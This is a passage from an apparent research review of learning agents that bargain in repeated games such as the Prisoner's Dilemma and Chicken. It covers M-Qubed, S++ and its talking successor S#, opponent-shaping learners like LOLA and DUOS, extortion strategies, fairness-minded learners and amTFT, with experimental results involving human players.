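Crandall counts an agent as exploited when its average payoff is below its maximin value. By this definition, Bully does not exploit M-Qubed in Chicken, because M-Qubed learns to swerve and gets 2, its maximin value. Bully also doesn't offer a compromise, whereas an associate that defects every second round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, leaving M-Qubed with an average payoff of 1.5, offers one on poor terms.

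A stricter test would compare the agent's payoff with the most it could have earned against this particular associate. If the associate is a program that always goes straight in Chicken, no strategy earns more than 2 a round, so swerving is the right response. But if the associate is a learner that would have started swerving after a few crashes, an agent that settles for 2 gives up the 3 it could have earned. M-Qubed gets the same payoffs in both cases, and it can only find out which associate it faces by holding out for a while.

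An agent that holds out in Chicken loses 1 a round, because a crash gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 2. If the associate gives way and both then swerve, the agent gains 1 a round. In a match of 10,000 rounds, holding out for 100 rounds is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the associate will then give way. But with a discount factor of 0.95, holding out for 14 rounds or more is not worthwhile even if the associate is certain to give way afterwards. Crandall and Goodrich acknowledged that discounting does not quite fit the goal of a high long-run average, but they kept it because it is convenient and because distant payoffs are hard to predict when associates learn.

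M-Qubed's optimistic initial estimates partly make up for this. In Chicken they start at 70, and against Bully the estimates for situations in which the associate has just swerved stay at 70 because those situations never occur. The 2005 version of M-Qubed therefore keeps making some random choices, at first in up to 4 per cent of rounds and less often later. These might reveal that an associate has become willing to swerve. But a single unexpected crash is a weak threat, and M-Qubed cannot keep punishing the associate until it changes.

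### Between the guarantee and a fair share

M-Qubed would satisfy the security property even if it defected in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and earned 1 per round, although its bargaining payoff is 3. The property also does not protect gains the agent has already made. After 10,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, M-Qubed is 20,000 points ahead of its maximin value, and an associate could take back all 20,000 without bringing M-Qubed's overall average below 1. M-Qubed's falling estimates would normally make it stop cooperating much sooner, but neither version's security theorem requires this.

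An agent cannot raise its guarantee to a fair share, because the maximin value is by definition the most it can secure with every associate. The agent must be able to drop any higher demand, so it needs a way to decide how long to insist, which the maximin value does not provide.

A guarantee could instead depend on what the particular associate would have allowed. Ordinary regret doesn't measure this, because it treats the associate's moves as fixed. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) studies a form of regret for repeated games that lets the comparison strategies change over time and places few restrictions on the associate. In principle, an agent's regret could then reflect compromises it missed.

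Crandall defended M-Qubed by pointing out that every other learner without information about its associates' payoffs was at least as easy to bully. Such information would show a learner how unequal the terms are, though not whether its associate is willing to give way. In the trial where one copy ended with 1.5 and the other with 4, the copy that kept cooperating could see only that 1.5 was more than 1.

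## Do spoken proposals make compromises easier to accept?

M-Qubed learns about its associate only from moves and payoffs, and it can need thousands of rounds to find a compromise that two people could agree on in a sentence. Words could also help a player who cannot tell a concession from a mistake, because the associate could explain what it is proposing. But the associate could say the same thing without meaning it. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when sending them neither lowers the sender's payoff nor commits anyone to anything.

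In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate should change nothing, because each player still gets a higher payoff by defecting. In a repeated game, a player can also threaten to punish the other for not complying, and can carry out the threat in later rounds. If the listener would lose more from the punishment than it would gain by defecting, it has a reason to comply even if it doubts the speaker's goodwill. Talk can then help the players settle on one of the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows.

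In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues built a learning agent that makes and responds to spoken proposals. The agent, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), adds speech to S++, an algorithm Crandall published in 2014. S++ can already offer and accept compromises through its actions.

### A menu of compromises

S++ knows both players' payoffs, as SPaM does, but it doesn't commit itself to one fair target. Before the first round it computes a set of complete strategies, called experts, and during play it learns which of them to follow. To find possible compromises, it looks for the joint play with the highest weighted total, using several values of the weight ω between 0 and 1:

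weighted total = ω × own payoff + (1 − ω) × associate's payoff

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation has a total of 3 whatever the weight. Exploiting the associate has a total of 5ω, and letting the associate exploit S++ has 5(1 − ω). With ω at 0.5, mutual cooperation wins by 3 to 2.5. With ω at 0.9, exploiting the associate wins with 4.5, and with ω at 0.1 the reverse wins. S++ then adds patterns that alternate between two of these outcomes, which gives it six in all:

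| Pattern | S++'s average | Associate's average |
|---|---|---|
| S++ exploits the associate every round | 5 | 0 |
| S++ exploits the associate every second round, otherwise both cooperate | 4 | 1.5 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| They take turns exploiting each other | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The associate exploits S++ every second round, otherwise both cooperate | 1.5 | 4 |
| The associate exploits S++ every round | 0 | 5 |

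S++ ignores longer cycles because an associate would find them hard to follow. The version that played with people kept five patterns from each game. One was closest to an egalitarian outcome. Two others gave one player as much as possible while leaving the other at least its maximin value, and the last two added variety.

Each pattern is the target of two experts, a trigger strategy and an expectant follower. The trigger strategy plays its part in the pattern and punishes an associate that doesn't do the same, so it both offers and enforces the compromise. The expectant follower plays the same part but never punishes, which makes it suitable for accepting a compromise. The other three experts are the maximin strategy, a "preventative" strategy, and a reinforcement learner that models the associate and can learn, for example, to defect against one that always cooperates.

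The trigger strategies punish until the associate has earned less than it would have without deviating. Suppose the target is mutual cooperation and the associate defects once, earning 5 instead of 3. The trigger strategy then defects. If the associate keeps defecting, it has 6 points after one round of punishment, the same as it would have earned by cooperating in both rounds, so the punishment continues. After another round it has 7 points instead of 9, and the trigger strategy returns to cooperation. If the associate instead cooperates during the punishment, it gets 0 in that round, so one round is enough.

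An expectant follower has no such defence, so when its target is mutual cooperation, it cooperates forever, even with an associate that always defects. S++ relies on its rule for choosing experts to switch away from the follower in time.

### Demanding first and conceding later

S++ chooses among experts much as a satisficing agent chooses among actions. It has an aspiration level α, and it gives every expert j a potential ρⱼ, the highest payoff per round it expects that expert could achieve. It then repeats the following steps:

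1. It keeps the experts whose potential is at least as high as its aspiration: E(t) = {experts j for which ρⱼ(t) ≥ α(t)}.
2. If its current expert has been earning enough to meet the aspiration, it stays with that expert. If not, it may pick another from E(t) at random.
3. It follows the chosen expert for m rounds and records its average payoff R.
4. It sets its new aspiration level to λᵐ × old level + (1 − λᵐ) × R, where λ is between 0 and 1.

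The exponent m in the last step has the same effect as applying the satisficing agent's update m times with a payoff of R.

Unlike a satisficing agent, S++ can settle into taking turns, because it treats an alternating pattern as a single option that it can repeat as long as the pattern remains profitable.

The pruning in step 1 determines how S++ bargains. With an aspiration of 3.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it drops the experts that aim at mutual cooperation, whose potential is 3, and keeps those that aim to exploit the associate. If the associate resists exploitation, payoffs stay low and the aspiration falls. Once it reaches 3, S++ can choose the cooperative experts again.

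Crandall and colleagues observed this sequence in Chicken. Two copies of S++ each began by trying to bully the other and moved to fair terms when that failed. S++ learned to give way when paired with Bully, and it taught a reinforcement learner to give way to it. S, an older algorithm without the pruning step, did not consistently teach the learner to give way, presumably because it sometimes switched to a less demanding expert before the learner had adapted.

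### Success with programs and failure with people

Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with other methods by testing 25 algorithms on the 144 types of two-player, two-action game in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. The algorithms played games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The researchers ranked each algorithm on six measures at each game length, producing 18 rankings per algorithm. The measures included average payoff, worst-case performance, survival in an evolving population and success in elimination tournaments. The table shows some of the results.

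| Algorithm | Mean of 18 ranks | Rank by average payoff, 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Manipulator | 3.7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Bully | 4.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 6.4 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Fictitious play | 8.1 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| M-Qubed | 13.2 | 14 | 20 | 4 |
| Q-learning | 14.4 | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Godfather | 15.3 | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 18.1 | 14 | 19 | 23 |

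S++ never ranked below second on any measure. M-Qubed did well only in the longest games, where it had time to learn. Godfather became less successful as games grew longer because it keeps making the same offer whatever its associate does.

Bully came third even though it cannot accept compromises, because many of the other algorithms adapt to it. How S++ played is therefore better evidence than its rank that it can compromise. It accepted Bully's terms when it could get nothing better, and it settled on fair terms with a copy of itself.

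The experts alone do not explain the success of S++. EEE, which usually follows the expert with the best record so far and sometimes tries another at random, had a mean rank of 9.1, and Exp3, a no-regret method, had a mean rank of 17.2. According to Crandall and colleagues, both established good relationships in far fewer situations than S++, even when they had the same experts.

In a study where neither the people nor the program S++ could speak, S++ reached agreement less consistently with people than with a copy of itself. Pairs of one person and S++ played the Nash bargaining solution in less than 30 per cent of rounds, across four games of at least 50 rounds each. Two people playing together did not cooperate consistently either, while two copies of S++ did.

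### From a proposal to an answer

S# uses the experts in S++ to decide what to say. Since every trigger strategy has a target and a rule for punishing, S# can state both in words. For each expert, it builds a small table of the stages the expert can be in, the events that move it between stages and the phrases that go with them.

When S# uses a trigger strategy, it first proposes a pattern of play and threatens to punish any departure from it. S# praises the associate for complying and complains if the associate departs from the pattern. If the associate has profited from the departure, S# also announces a punishment. It expresses satisfaction while punishing, then says it forgives the associate and repeats the proposal. Nearly all the phrases can be used in any game because they refer to fairness, expectations, punishment and forgiveness.

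To respond to a proposal, S# looks for experts with the same target. It then chooses from a smaller set than S++ would:

E(t) = {experts j that match the associate's latest proposal and for which ρⱼ(t) ≥ α(t)}

If this set is empty, S# ignores the proposal and chooses from all the experts that meet its aspiration. It also listens less often to an associate that has broken its own proposals. Otherwise, an associate could repeatedly propose mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and then defect, and S# would accept whenever its aspiration was 3 or less.

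In *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018), S# can accept a proposal, reject it because it does not trust the associate, or reject it because the terms seem unfair. The table shows all three answers to one proposal, "let's always cooperate". In this simplified example, λᵐ is 0.9 and the associate repeats the proposal each time.

| Aspiration | How S# treats the proposal | What happens next | Average payoff |
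|---|---|---|---|
| 3.40 | Rejects it as unfair, because mutual cooperation pays 3 | S# demands more, the associate refuses, and both defect | 1 |
| 3.16 | Rejects it as unfair | Both defect again | 1 |
| 2.94 | Accepts it | S# picks the expectant follower and cooperates, but the associate defects | 0 |
| 2.65 | May reject it from distrust, although the terms are good enough | S# chooses among all experts that meet its aspiration | |

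S#'s aspiration, the payoff it would settle for, fell because its payoffs were low, and would have fallen just as far if the associate had been silent. Once S# would accept 3, the associate's proposal narrowed its choice to the two experts that aim at mutual cooperation. S++ would have chosen from a longer list that still included the more demanding experts, and might have kept trying to exploit an associate that was ready to cooperate.

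S# can accept a proposal and still make its cooperation conditional, because both the trigger strategy and the expectant follower match the proposal. If S# had picked the trigger strategy in the third row, it would have punished the associate's first defection.

S# can also reject a proposal that pays enough if none of its ready-made targets matches it. Suppose an associate proposes that both cooperate for two rounds and S# then lets itself be exploited for one. This would pay S# an average of 2 per round, twice its maximin value, but S# has no trigger strategy or expectant follower with a three-round cycle, so the associate would have to propose something simpler.

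### Three games with and without talk

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies of S# and its forerunners in which 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game through a computer that hid whom they were playing with. In some games, both players could send messages from a fixed list before each round, and neither saw the other's message before sending its own.

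The Alternator Game has three actions per player and rewards taking turns. In the version that Oudah and colleagues used in 2018, the best arrangement gives one player 100 and the other 40, then reverses the roles, so each averages 70. A player who has just accepted 40 needs to know that the other intends to accept 40 in the next round, and the other player can communicate this by proposing to alternate.

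Talk doubled the share of rounds in which pairs played the bargaining solution, both when two people played together and when a person played with S#. Talk also helped pairs reach their first two consecutive rounds of cooperation sooner. Two copies of S++ did about as well without talking as people did when they could talk. Two copies of S# that could talk did better than any pair that included a person.

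S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. Even so, participants rated S# and human partners about equally for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of communication. They were also about as likely to think S# was human as they were to think a human partner was.

The results do not show how much of the improvement came from S# accepting people's proposals and how much came from people accepting S#'s. A pair's cooperation rate depends on both players, and everyone was free to propose, accept and break any deal. Measuring acceptance separately would again require an associate that insists on reasonable terms.

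Keeping agreements also mattered. After two consecutive rounds of cooperation, S# usually continued to cooperate. Many people tried something else, and this almost always reduced their earnings. A sizable share of the participants also broke verbal promises. S# typically kept its promises because it derived them from the plan it was about to follow.

To estimate how much this behaviour reduced cooperation, Crandall and colleagues calculated how often pairs of people could have cooperated if everyone had been both loyal and honest in these ways. They found that such pairs could have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of S#. The calculation assumes that the players would otherwise have behaved the same, which is a strong assumption. People who could rely on each other's promises might have made different proposals from the start, and some might have been more tempted to cheat.

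S#'s honesty about its plans also lets an associate take advantage of them, so S# talks less when the associate repeatedly ignores its proposals. Crandall and colleagues' second reason for this rule is that people use silence to show displeasure.

### Speaking without listening

S# both makes proposals and responds to them, but one of its predecessors, which Crandall and colleagues call S#-, only made them. S#- appears to be the system that Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015) used on a small humanoid robot in *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*. The robot talked to people as they played but did not take what they said into account.

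One of the two games was a version of the four-gate grid in which SPaM's forerunner had taught people to cooperate. In this version, each player got 16 if both avoided the shortest route and 7 if both tried it. If only one took it, that player got 22 and the other got nothing.

The other was the Block Game, in which two players take turns picking from nine numbered blocks until each has three. A player scores the sum of its blocks if they all have the same colour, all have the same shape or all differ in both, and loses points otherwise. The three squares are worth 40 and the three triangles 10. Either player can secure 18 by collecting blocks that all differ. The best compromise is to alternate who gets the squares, which gives each player an average of 25.

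Accepting that compromise requires trust, because the player who goes without the squares first settles for 10 instead of 18 and has to wait a round for its turn to take them. If its associate takes the squares silently, the player can't tell whether the associate hopes to alternate or intends to take them every time.

Oudah's team tried two kinds of talk. With feedback, the robot commented on what had just happened, using praise, complaints and insults. With planning talk, it also announced what it intended to do, such as cooperate, punish or take turns. Each version of the program played with twelve people, and 24 people played in pairs for comparison in each condition. The table shows how many of the twelve pairings had reached the best compromise by the end of about 50 rounds, with some pairings counted as half.

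| Players | Grid with gates | Block Game |
|---|---|---|
| Person and silent program | 5 | 1.5 |
| Person and robot with feedback | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Person and robot with feedback and plans | 9.5 | 9 |
| Two people, silent | 3 | 2 |
| Two people, talking | 12 | 7 |

Feedback alone made little difference. When the robot also announced its plans, most people reached the best compromise with it, and in the second half of the Block Game it earned more on average than people who were talking to each other. Over the last ten rounds of the games, it also earned significantly more than the silent program, which the robot that gave only feedback did not. People rated the robot as more intelligent when it announced its plans.

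The comparison between the silent program and the talking robot is flawed because people who played with the program did not know whether their associate was human, while those in the later study could see a robot. The comparison between the two kinds of talk does not have this flaw, since both groups saw the robot, but each group had only twelve people.

This is the closest thing to a test of an agent that can offer compromises but not accept them. It isn't quite one, because the robot couldn't understand what people said but still responded to what they did. Its experts still included expectant followers, and it could settle into a pattern that a person had started. Its success shows that people can accept clear terms from a machine, but not how much more the robot would have achieved if it had understood theirs. Oudah and colleagues expected substantially more.

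### Listening without speaking

Three years later, Oudah and colleagues studied the opposite case by giving the same playing strategy several manners of speaking. One version, Thumper, took account of people's proposals but never spoke. The other three also spoke. Carnegie, based on Dale Carnegie's advice on winning friends, was courteous. Spock stated plans and facts without emotion. Biff made the same proposals but insulted people.

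The team recruited 96 people in Abu Dhabi, and each played four games of 50 rounds, with a different version in each. They could use set phrases to propose patterns of play and to accept or reject proposals, and write other messages freely. They earned money according to their payoffs.

Thumper had less influence on people than any version that spoke. It earned less, and people cooperated with it less often. Even Biff did better, so insulting proposals were more useful than none for influencing people, though Biff's rudeness lowered people's opinion of it compared with the courteous version. A player that listens but stays silent can accept an offer only if the other player makes one, and it cannot explain that its punishment is meant to achieve a fairer deal.

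How S# refused a proposal seemed to matter little as long as it was not rude. One version, Carnegie, asked associates it distrusted to show that they could be trusted, and asked for a fairer proposal when one was unfair. Another version, Spock, said "I don't accept your proposal" in both cases. The two did equally well on all four measures of influence and popularity. They differed in many other ways, so this is not a direct test of giving reasons, but if reasons had been very valuable, Spock should have done worse without them.

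A second study, with 48 people in Utah, tested Carnegie without the ability to exchange plans. The full version outperformed an equally polite one that could neither announce plans nor understand proposals. This limited version did no better than a silent one that also could not understand proposals. As with the robot in 2015, comments on the game did little good unless they came with a plan.

Together the studies cover most combinations of speaking and listening, though not within one experiment.

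| Agent | Announces plans | Responds to spoken plans | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | No | No | Bargaining solution in under 30% of rounds |
| S#- | Yes | No | Best compromise in 9 of 12 pairings in the Block Game |
| S# as Thumper | No | Yes | Less influence than versions that spoke |
| S# | Yes | Yes | Twice as much cooperation as without talk |

The rows come from different games and different groups of people, so comparing them cannot show how much speaking and listening each contribute. Thumper's results show the value of speaking when the agent already listens. To measure the value of listening in the same way, an experimenter would have to pair people with both S# and S#- in the same games. Crandall and colleagues reported that speaking and listening both helped when copies of the algorithm played each other. But copies of S# choose proposals from the same menu and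 usually honor them, so listening should be easier and safer for them than for an agent playing with people.

### How far to believe a proposal

An agent that listens has to decide how much a promise is worth before it has any experience of the associate keeping one. To compare two ways of deciding, Oudah and colleagues also built a talking version of EEE, called EEE#. It has the same experts as S# but no aspiration level. When the associate makes a proposal, EEE# re-estimates the value of each expert that matches it:

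value = w × payoff promised by the proposal + (1 − w) × average payoff the expert has earned

w = 1/(1 + n/9), where n is the number of rounds EEE# has followed that expert

EEE# therefore assumes the associate will keep to the proposal until it has tried it. Suppose an associate keeps proposing mutual cooperation, worth 60 per round in this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but always defects. If EEE# follows the matching expectant follower, it earns 0. Its estimate for that expert starts at 60 and falls to 30 after 9 rounds and to 20, the payoff from mutual defection, after 18. EEE# may switch sooner to the trigger strategy with the same target, because it still values that untried expert at 60.

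In the study with 96 people, half played with versions of EEE# and half with versions of S#. EEE# often settled for arrangements that gave people much more than it got. When a person exploited it, EEE# retaliated in the next round 27 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for S#. So people earned more with EEE# than with S#, while the versions of S# that spoke earned more than the versions of EEE# that spoke.

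EEE# also differs from S# in how it picks experts when nobody has proposed anything, so this result may not be due to believing people's promises. Its leniency mainly hurt its own payoffs. A designer might have accepted lower payoffs if leniency made people want to play with the agent again, but it didn't clearly do so. S# could hold out for better terms without losing people's goodwill, provided it did so politely. People were about as willing to continue with S# as with EEE#, and they rated the two agents' character similarly when both were courteous or neutral.

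EEE# also gives people a reason when it rejects a proposal. One would expect the reason to be distrust when the promised payoff is higher than the program's best estimate, since the deal would be worth accepting if the promise were reliable. Otherwise, one would expect the reason to be unfair terms. The rule in the paper's supplement reverses these reasons, apparently by mistake. If the program followed the rule as printed, it would have told people who made generous offers that they were asking for too much.

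### What S# takes for granted

All these results concern two players who know both payoff tables and play the same game every round. Crandall and colleagues list larger groups, imperfect information and payoffs that change from round to round as future work. Their studies of S# with people covered five games, chosen to represent different kinds of conflict.

S# responds to its associate's latest proposal, but with a third player it could receive two proposals that cannot both be carried out, and it has no rule for choosing between them. Punishments would also be harder to target, because in many games an action that lowers the payoff of an associate that broke an agreement also lowers the payoff of one that kept it.

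S# needs the other player's payoffs to compute its menu and to determine whether that player has profited from breaking a deal. M-Qubed does not need them. An agent that had to ask the other player for its payoffs could get false answers, because that player might obtain better terms by exaggerating how much it would lose by conceding.

The fixed list of phrases limits what the players can agree on. In simple games, they can name the actions they propose. When a round consists of many moves, S# uses descriptions such as "cooperative" and "fair", or says which player will get the higher payoff, and leaves its associate to work out the details. In the Block Game, "fair" could mean 18 points each in every round or taking turns at 40 and 10. The 2015 robot avoided this ambiguity by saying that the players should take turns and whose turn it was. Agents built on language models can negotiate in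 free-form text, but they may still respond badly to a proposal they understand.

S#'s designers also chose the strategies it uses to accept compromises. They gave it expectant followers, had it consider five compromises and limited each cycle to two rounds. S# learns which of these strategies to follow with a given associate. If an associate proposes a way of cooperating that the designers left out, S# does not learn it.

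## Do deep reinforcement learners accept terms other than their own?

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the ready-made strategies that S# chooses from. The network turns what has happened so far into a choice of action, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine this choice, to raise the agent's payoff. Such an agent could in principle learn to accept an offer nobody foresaw. Whether it does depends on which associates it trains with and what the training rewards.

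### Steering how an associate learns

The simplest learner of this kind, called a naive learner, calculates how its payoff would change if it adjusted each of its parameters slightly while the other player stayed the same. It then takes a small step in the direction that increases its payoff fastest. It is a follower, and two naive learners usually end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which allows for the fact that the associate is learning too. This began the work on opponent shaping. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give LOLA's update as a formula that amounts to this:

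change in own parameters = δ × (effect of own parameters on own payoff) + δη × (effect of the associate's parameters on own payoff) × (effect of own parameters on the associate's next learning step)

Here δ and η are the two players' step sizes. The part before the plus sign is the step a naive learner would take, and the rest is a form of teaching.

An example in which each player has one parameter shows how the formula produces an offer. In a long Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the agent defects after the associate defects and cooperates with probability r after the associate cooperates. The associate cooperates with probability q whatever happened before. Both r and q start at 0.2. Raising r lowers the agent's payoff by 0.24 per unit, so a naive learner would reduce it. But a higher r also makes cooperation more attractive to the associate. The agent's payoff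 rises by 3.72 per unit of q, and the associate's incentive to raise q grows by 3.6 per unit of r. With η at 0.1, the teaching part is 0.1 × 3.72 × 3.6, or 1.34. This is more than the 0.24 loss, so LOLA raises r. Once r passes about 0.28, the associate earns more by cooperating more often, and its own learning starts to raise q.

A LOLA agent still learns to increase its own payoff, so an associate can shape it in turn. But the LOLA agent needs access to the associate's payoffs, its learning rule and either its parameters or a model of them. It also assumes the associate is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet.

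Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, works with advantages instead of the associate's learning step. An action's advantage is how much more it earns than the agent's usual play in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the quantity that the agent learns to increase. With one associate, it is:

adjusted advantage = own advantage now + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (associate's advantage now)

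Suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the agent's only past advantage is +2 from the last round, which is discounted to 1.8. Cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the associate. The adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = 1.43, so training reinforces cooperation. If the past advantage were −2 instead, the adjusted advantage would be −3.43, and training would discourage cooperation. The agent therefore learns to return good and bad treatment, much as tit-for-tat does.

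Whether treatment counts as good depends on what the agent has come to expect. If an associate always takes the larger share, doing so again no longer produces a negative advantage. The formula rewards reciprocity but has no standard for dividing the gains.

### When shapers meet

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, ran a tournament that shows how shapers treat each other. They had hoped to include Advantage Alignment, but their reconstruction did not reproduce its published Prisoner's Dilemma result in any of six attempts. The fault may lie in the reconstruction, because the original team released no code for that experiment.

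Lee and colleagues' own entrant, DUOS, uses a learning rule that was itself learned. After each match of 20 rounds, a network changes DUOS's probability of cooperating in each situation, based on how often each situation came up, what the associate did there and what DUOS earned. They trained this network to maximise DUOS's payoff over 100 matches with the same associate. In the first stage of training, copies of DUOS and naive learners each made up 40 per cent of the associates. The rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later stages added associates trained to exploit DUOS.

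The other entrants included M-FOS and SHAPER, two shapers trained against naive learners, and LOLA-OM, a version of LOLA that estimates the associate's strategy from its moves. The table shows average payoffs per round over 50 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1.

| Pair | First player's average | Second player's average |
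|---|---|---|
| DUOS and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| SHAPER and naive learner | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| LOLA-OM and naive learner | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| Two copies of DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| DUOS and LOLA-OM | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| DUOS and SHAPER | 1.93 | 2.13 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |

The naive learner accepts almost any terms. Against DUOS, it ends up cooperating in 93 per cent of rounds while DUOS cooperates in 16 per cent, and its average payoff is below the 1 it could have secured by defecting. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's strategy frozen after the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds, so it had been responding to DUOS's continual changes in strategy. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports similar exploitation between language models.

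Most shapers do badly with each other because they have learned to extract concessions but few have learned to make them. DUOS cooperates with copies of itself, including copies from separate training runs, but all of these were trained by the same method. M-FOS's results in self-play depended heavily on its training partners. The version trained against naive learners came close to last, while one that increasingly trained with another M-FOS learner averaged 2.99.

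M-FOS and SHAPER can coordinate when neither has anything to extract from the other. In this version of the Stag Hunt, where the best outcome gives each player a payoff of 4, they averaged 3.97 each.

In Chicken, DUOS refused terms that it should have accepted. In this version, mutual swerving gave each player 3, a crash gave each 0, and a player who swerved alone got 1. Against M-FOS, which nearly always went straight, the naive learner swerved and averaged 0.98, close to the maximin value of 1, while DUOS kept crashing and averaged 0.11. Its rule was trained only on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where answering defection with defection is sensible, and a rule trained on Chicken scored higher overall. But DUOS averaged 2.44 with LOLA-OM in Chicken, so it can reach a good compromise with at least one unfamiliar associate that also makes concessions.

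No entrant simply offered fair terms and insisted on them, so the tournament shows who extracts concessions from whom more clearly than who can accept a reasonable offer.

### Training with many kinds of partner

An agent that expects many different associates has to find out which one it is facing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used this need to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agents are sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a match, so they can adapt during its 100 rounds without changing their parameters. Each agent played half of its training matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, which had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The agent was not told which kind of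 associate it had.

Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under two different training methods. They ended up defecting if they trained only with another learner, or if Weis and colleagues told them at the start who their co-player was. An agent with this information can treat fixed strategies and fellow learners differently. Without it, the agent has to adapt to its co-player in every match, which lets the co-player influence it.

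The team then took the process apart. An agent trained only with the random strategies learned to identify its associate and move to a best response within a match. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, a way of playing that makes cooperation the associate's best response but keeps most of the gain. For example, a player can do the following in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma:

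- After mutual cooperation, it cooperates with probability 11/13.
- After exploiting the associate, it cooperates with probability 7/26.
- After the associate has exploited it, it cooperates with probability 1/2.
- After mutual defection, it defects.

An associate that always cooperates against this strategy averages 1.91, while the extorter averages 3.73. The associate still gets more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so a good follower accepts these terms.

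Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters with each other. Each one's pressure made the other cooperate more within a match, and training then reinforced the change until both cooperated. These agents can be shaped towards a fair deal or a bad one for the same reason, and the outcome depends on whether they can also push back.

Mutual cooperation may be easier to reach in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in other games, because the two players are in identical positions and pressure from equally capable agents can balance there. When one player has more to gain or less to lose, the pressures may not balance at terms both would call fair.

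### A learner that prefers equal payoffs

A designer can also build a preference for fair terms into the agent's learning objective. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) tested such a learner using simple strategies instead of neural networks. Each strategy was a set of five probabilities, the same kind that Weis and colleagues used for their fixed associates. Learners occasionally tried a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner kept the change if its own payoff rose. A fairness-minded learner judged the change by either the two players' total payoff or the gap between their payoffs, and it used the gap more often when the current gap was larger.

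In one test, a player could give up 1 unit of reward to give the other player 2. About 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation, compared with most pairs that had one fairness-minded learner.

When both learners start by defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the fairness-minded learner starts cooperating occasionally to raise the total. The selfish learner then earns more than the fairness-minded one, and this gap leads the fairness-minded learner to cooperate less wherever its cooperation isn't returned. Its cooperation becomes conditional, and at some point the selfish learner earns more by cooperating too. Both aims are necessary, since learners that cared only about the total let themselves be exploited, and those that cared only about equality settled for equal but low payoffs.

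The method also led learners to compromise by taking turns. In a game where mutual cooperation paid 3 each and alternating exploitation averaged 4, two selfish learners typically failed to cooperate at all, while a mixed pair, one selfish and one fairness-minded, usually took turns. In a relative of the Battle of the Sexes, two selfish learners often settled permanently on the outcome that one of them preferred, while mixed pairs reliably alternated. In the Stag Hunt, which was harder, even two fairness-minded learners could get stuck at an equal but poor outcome, because neither could raise the total alone.

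It takes time to make offers that a selfish learner accepts. McAvoy and colleagues let learning rules compete in a population. Selfishness won when payoffs were compared after fewer than about 20 learning steps, and fairness-mindedness won when they were compared after about 60.

People, too, turn down profitable terms they find unfair. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played the Prisoner's Dilemma with a computer program. Whether the program was extortionate or generous, people would have earned the most by cooperating steadily. They cooperated in 31 per cent of rounds at first, and this rose to 85 per cent with the generous program but only 33 per cent with the strongly extortionate one. In a related experiment where people knew they were playing a computer, the difference disappeared.

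A fairness-minded learner resists unequal terms in the same way, because it responds to any gap in payoffs by trying to close it. This protects it from extortion, but it also means the learner has a fixed standard of equal payoffs, which an associate may not share.

### Keeping to one agreement

Some agents learn a particular agreement before they meet a partner and then enforce it. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduced the best-known example, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), a version of tit-for-tat designed for games in which cooperating takes many moves. In the paper's game Coins, two players move around a grid and get 1 point for each coin they collect. If a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. No single move counts as cooperating, so an agent has to learn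 which patterns of play are cooperative.

Training produces two strategies, both through self-play. One comes from rewarding each player for the pair's total payoff, and the other from rewarding each player only for its own. Once amTFT meets an associate, it does the following:

1. It plays the cooperative strategy.
2. When the associate makes an unexpected move, it simulates how the game would continue after that move and after the expected one. The difference in the associate's payoff goes into a running account.
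3. When the account passes a threshold, it plays the selfish strategy for a while, long enough to cost the associate more than it gained, much as the trigger strategies in S++ do.
4. It returns to cooperation, whatever the associate did in the meantime.

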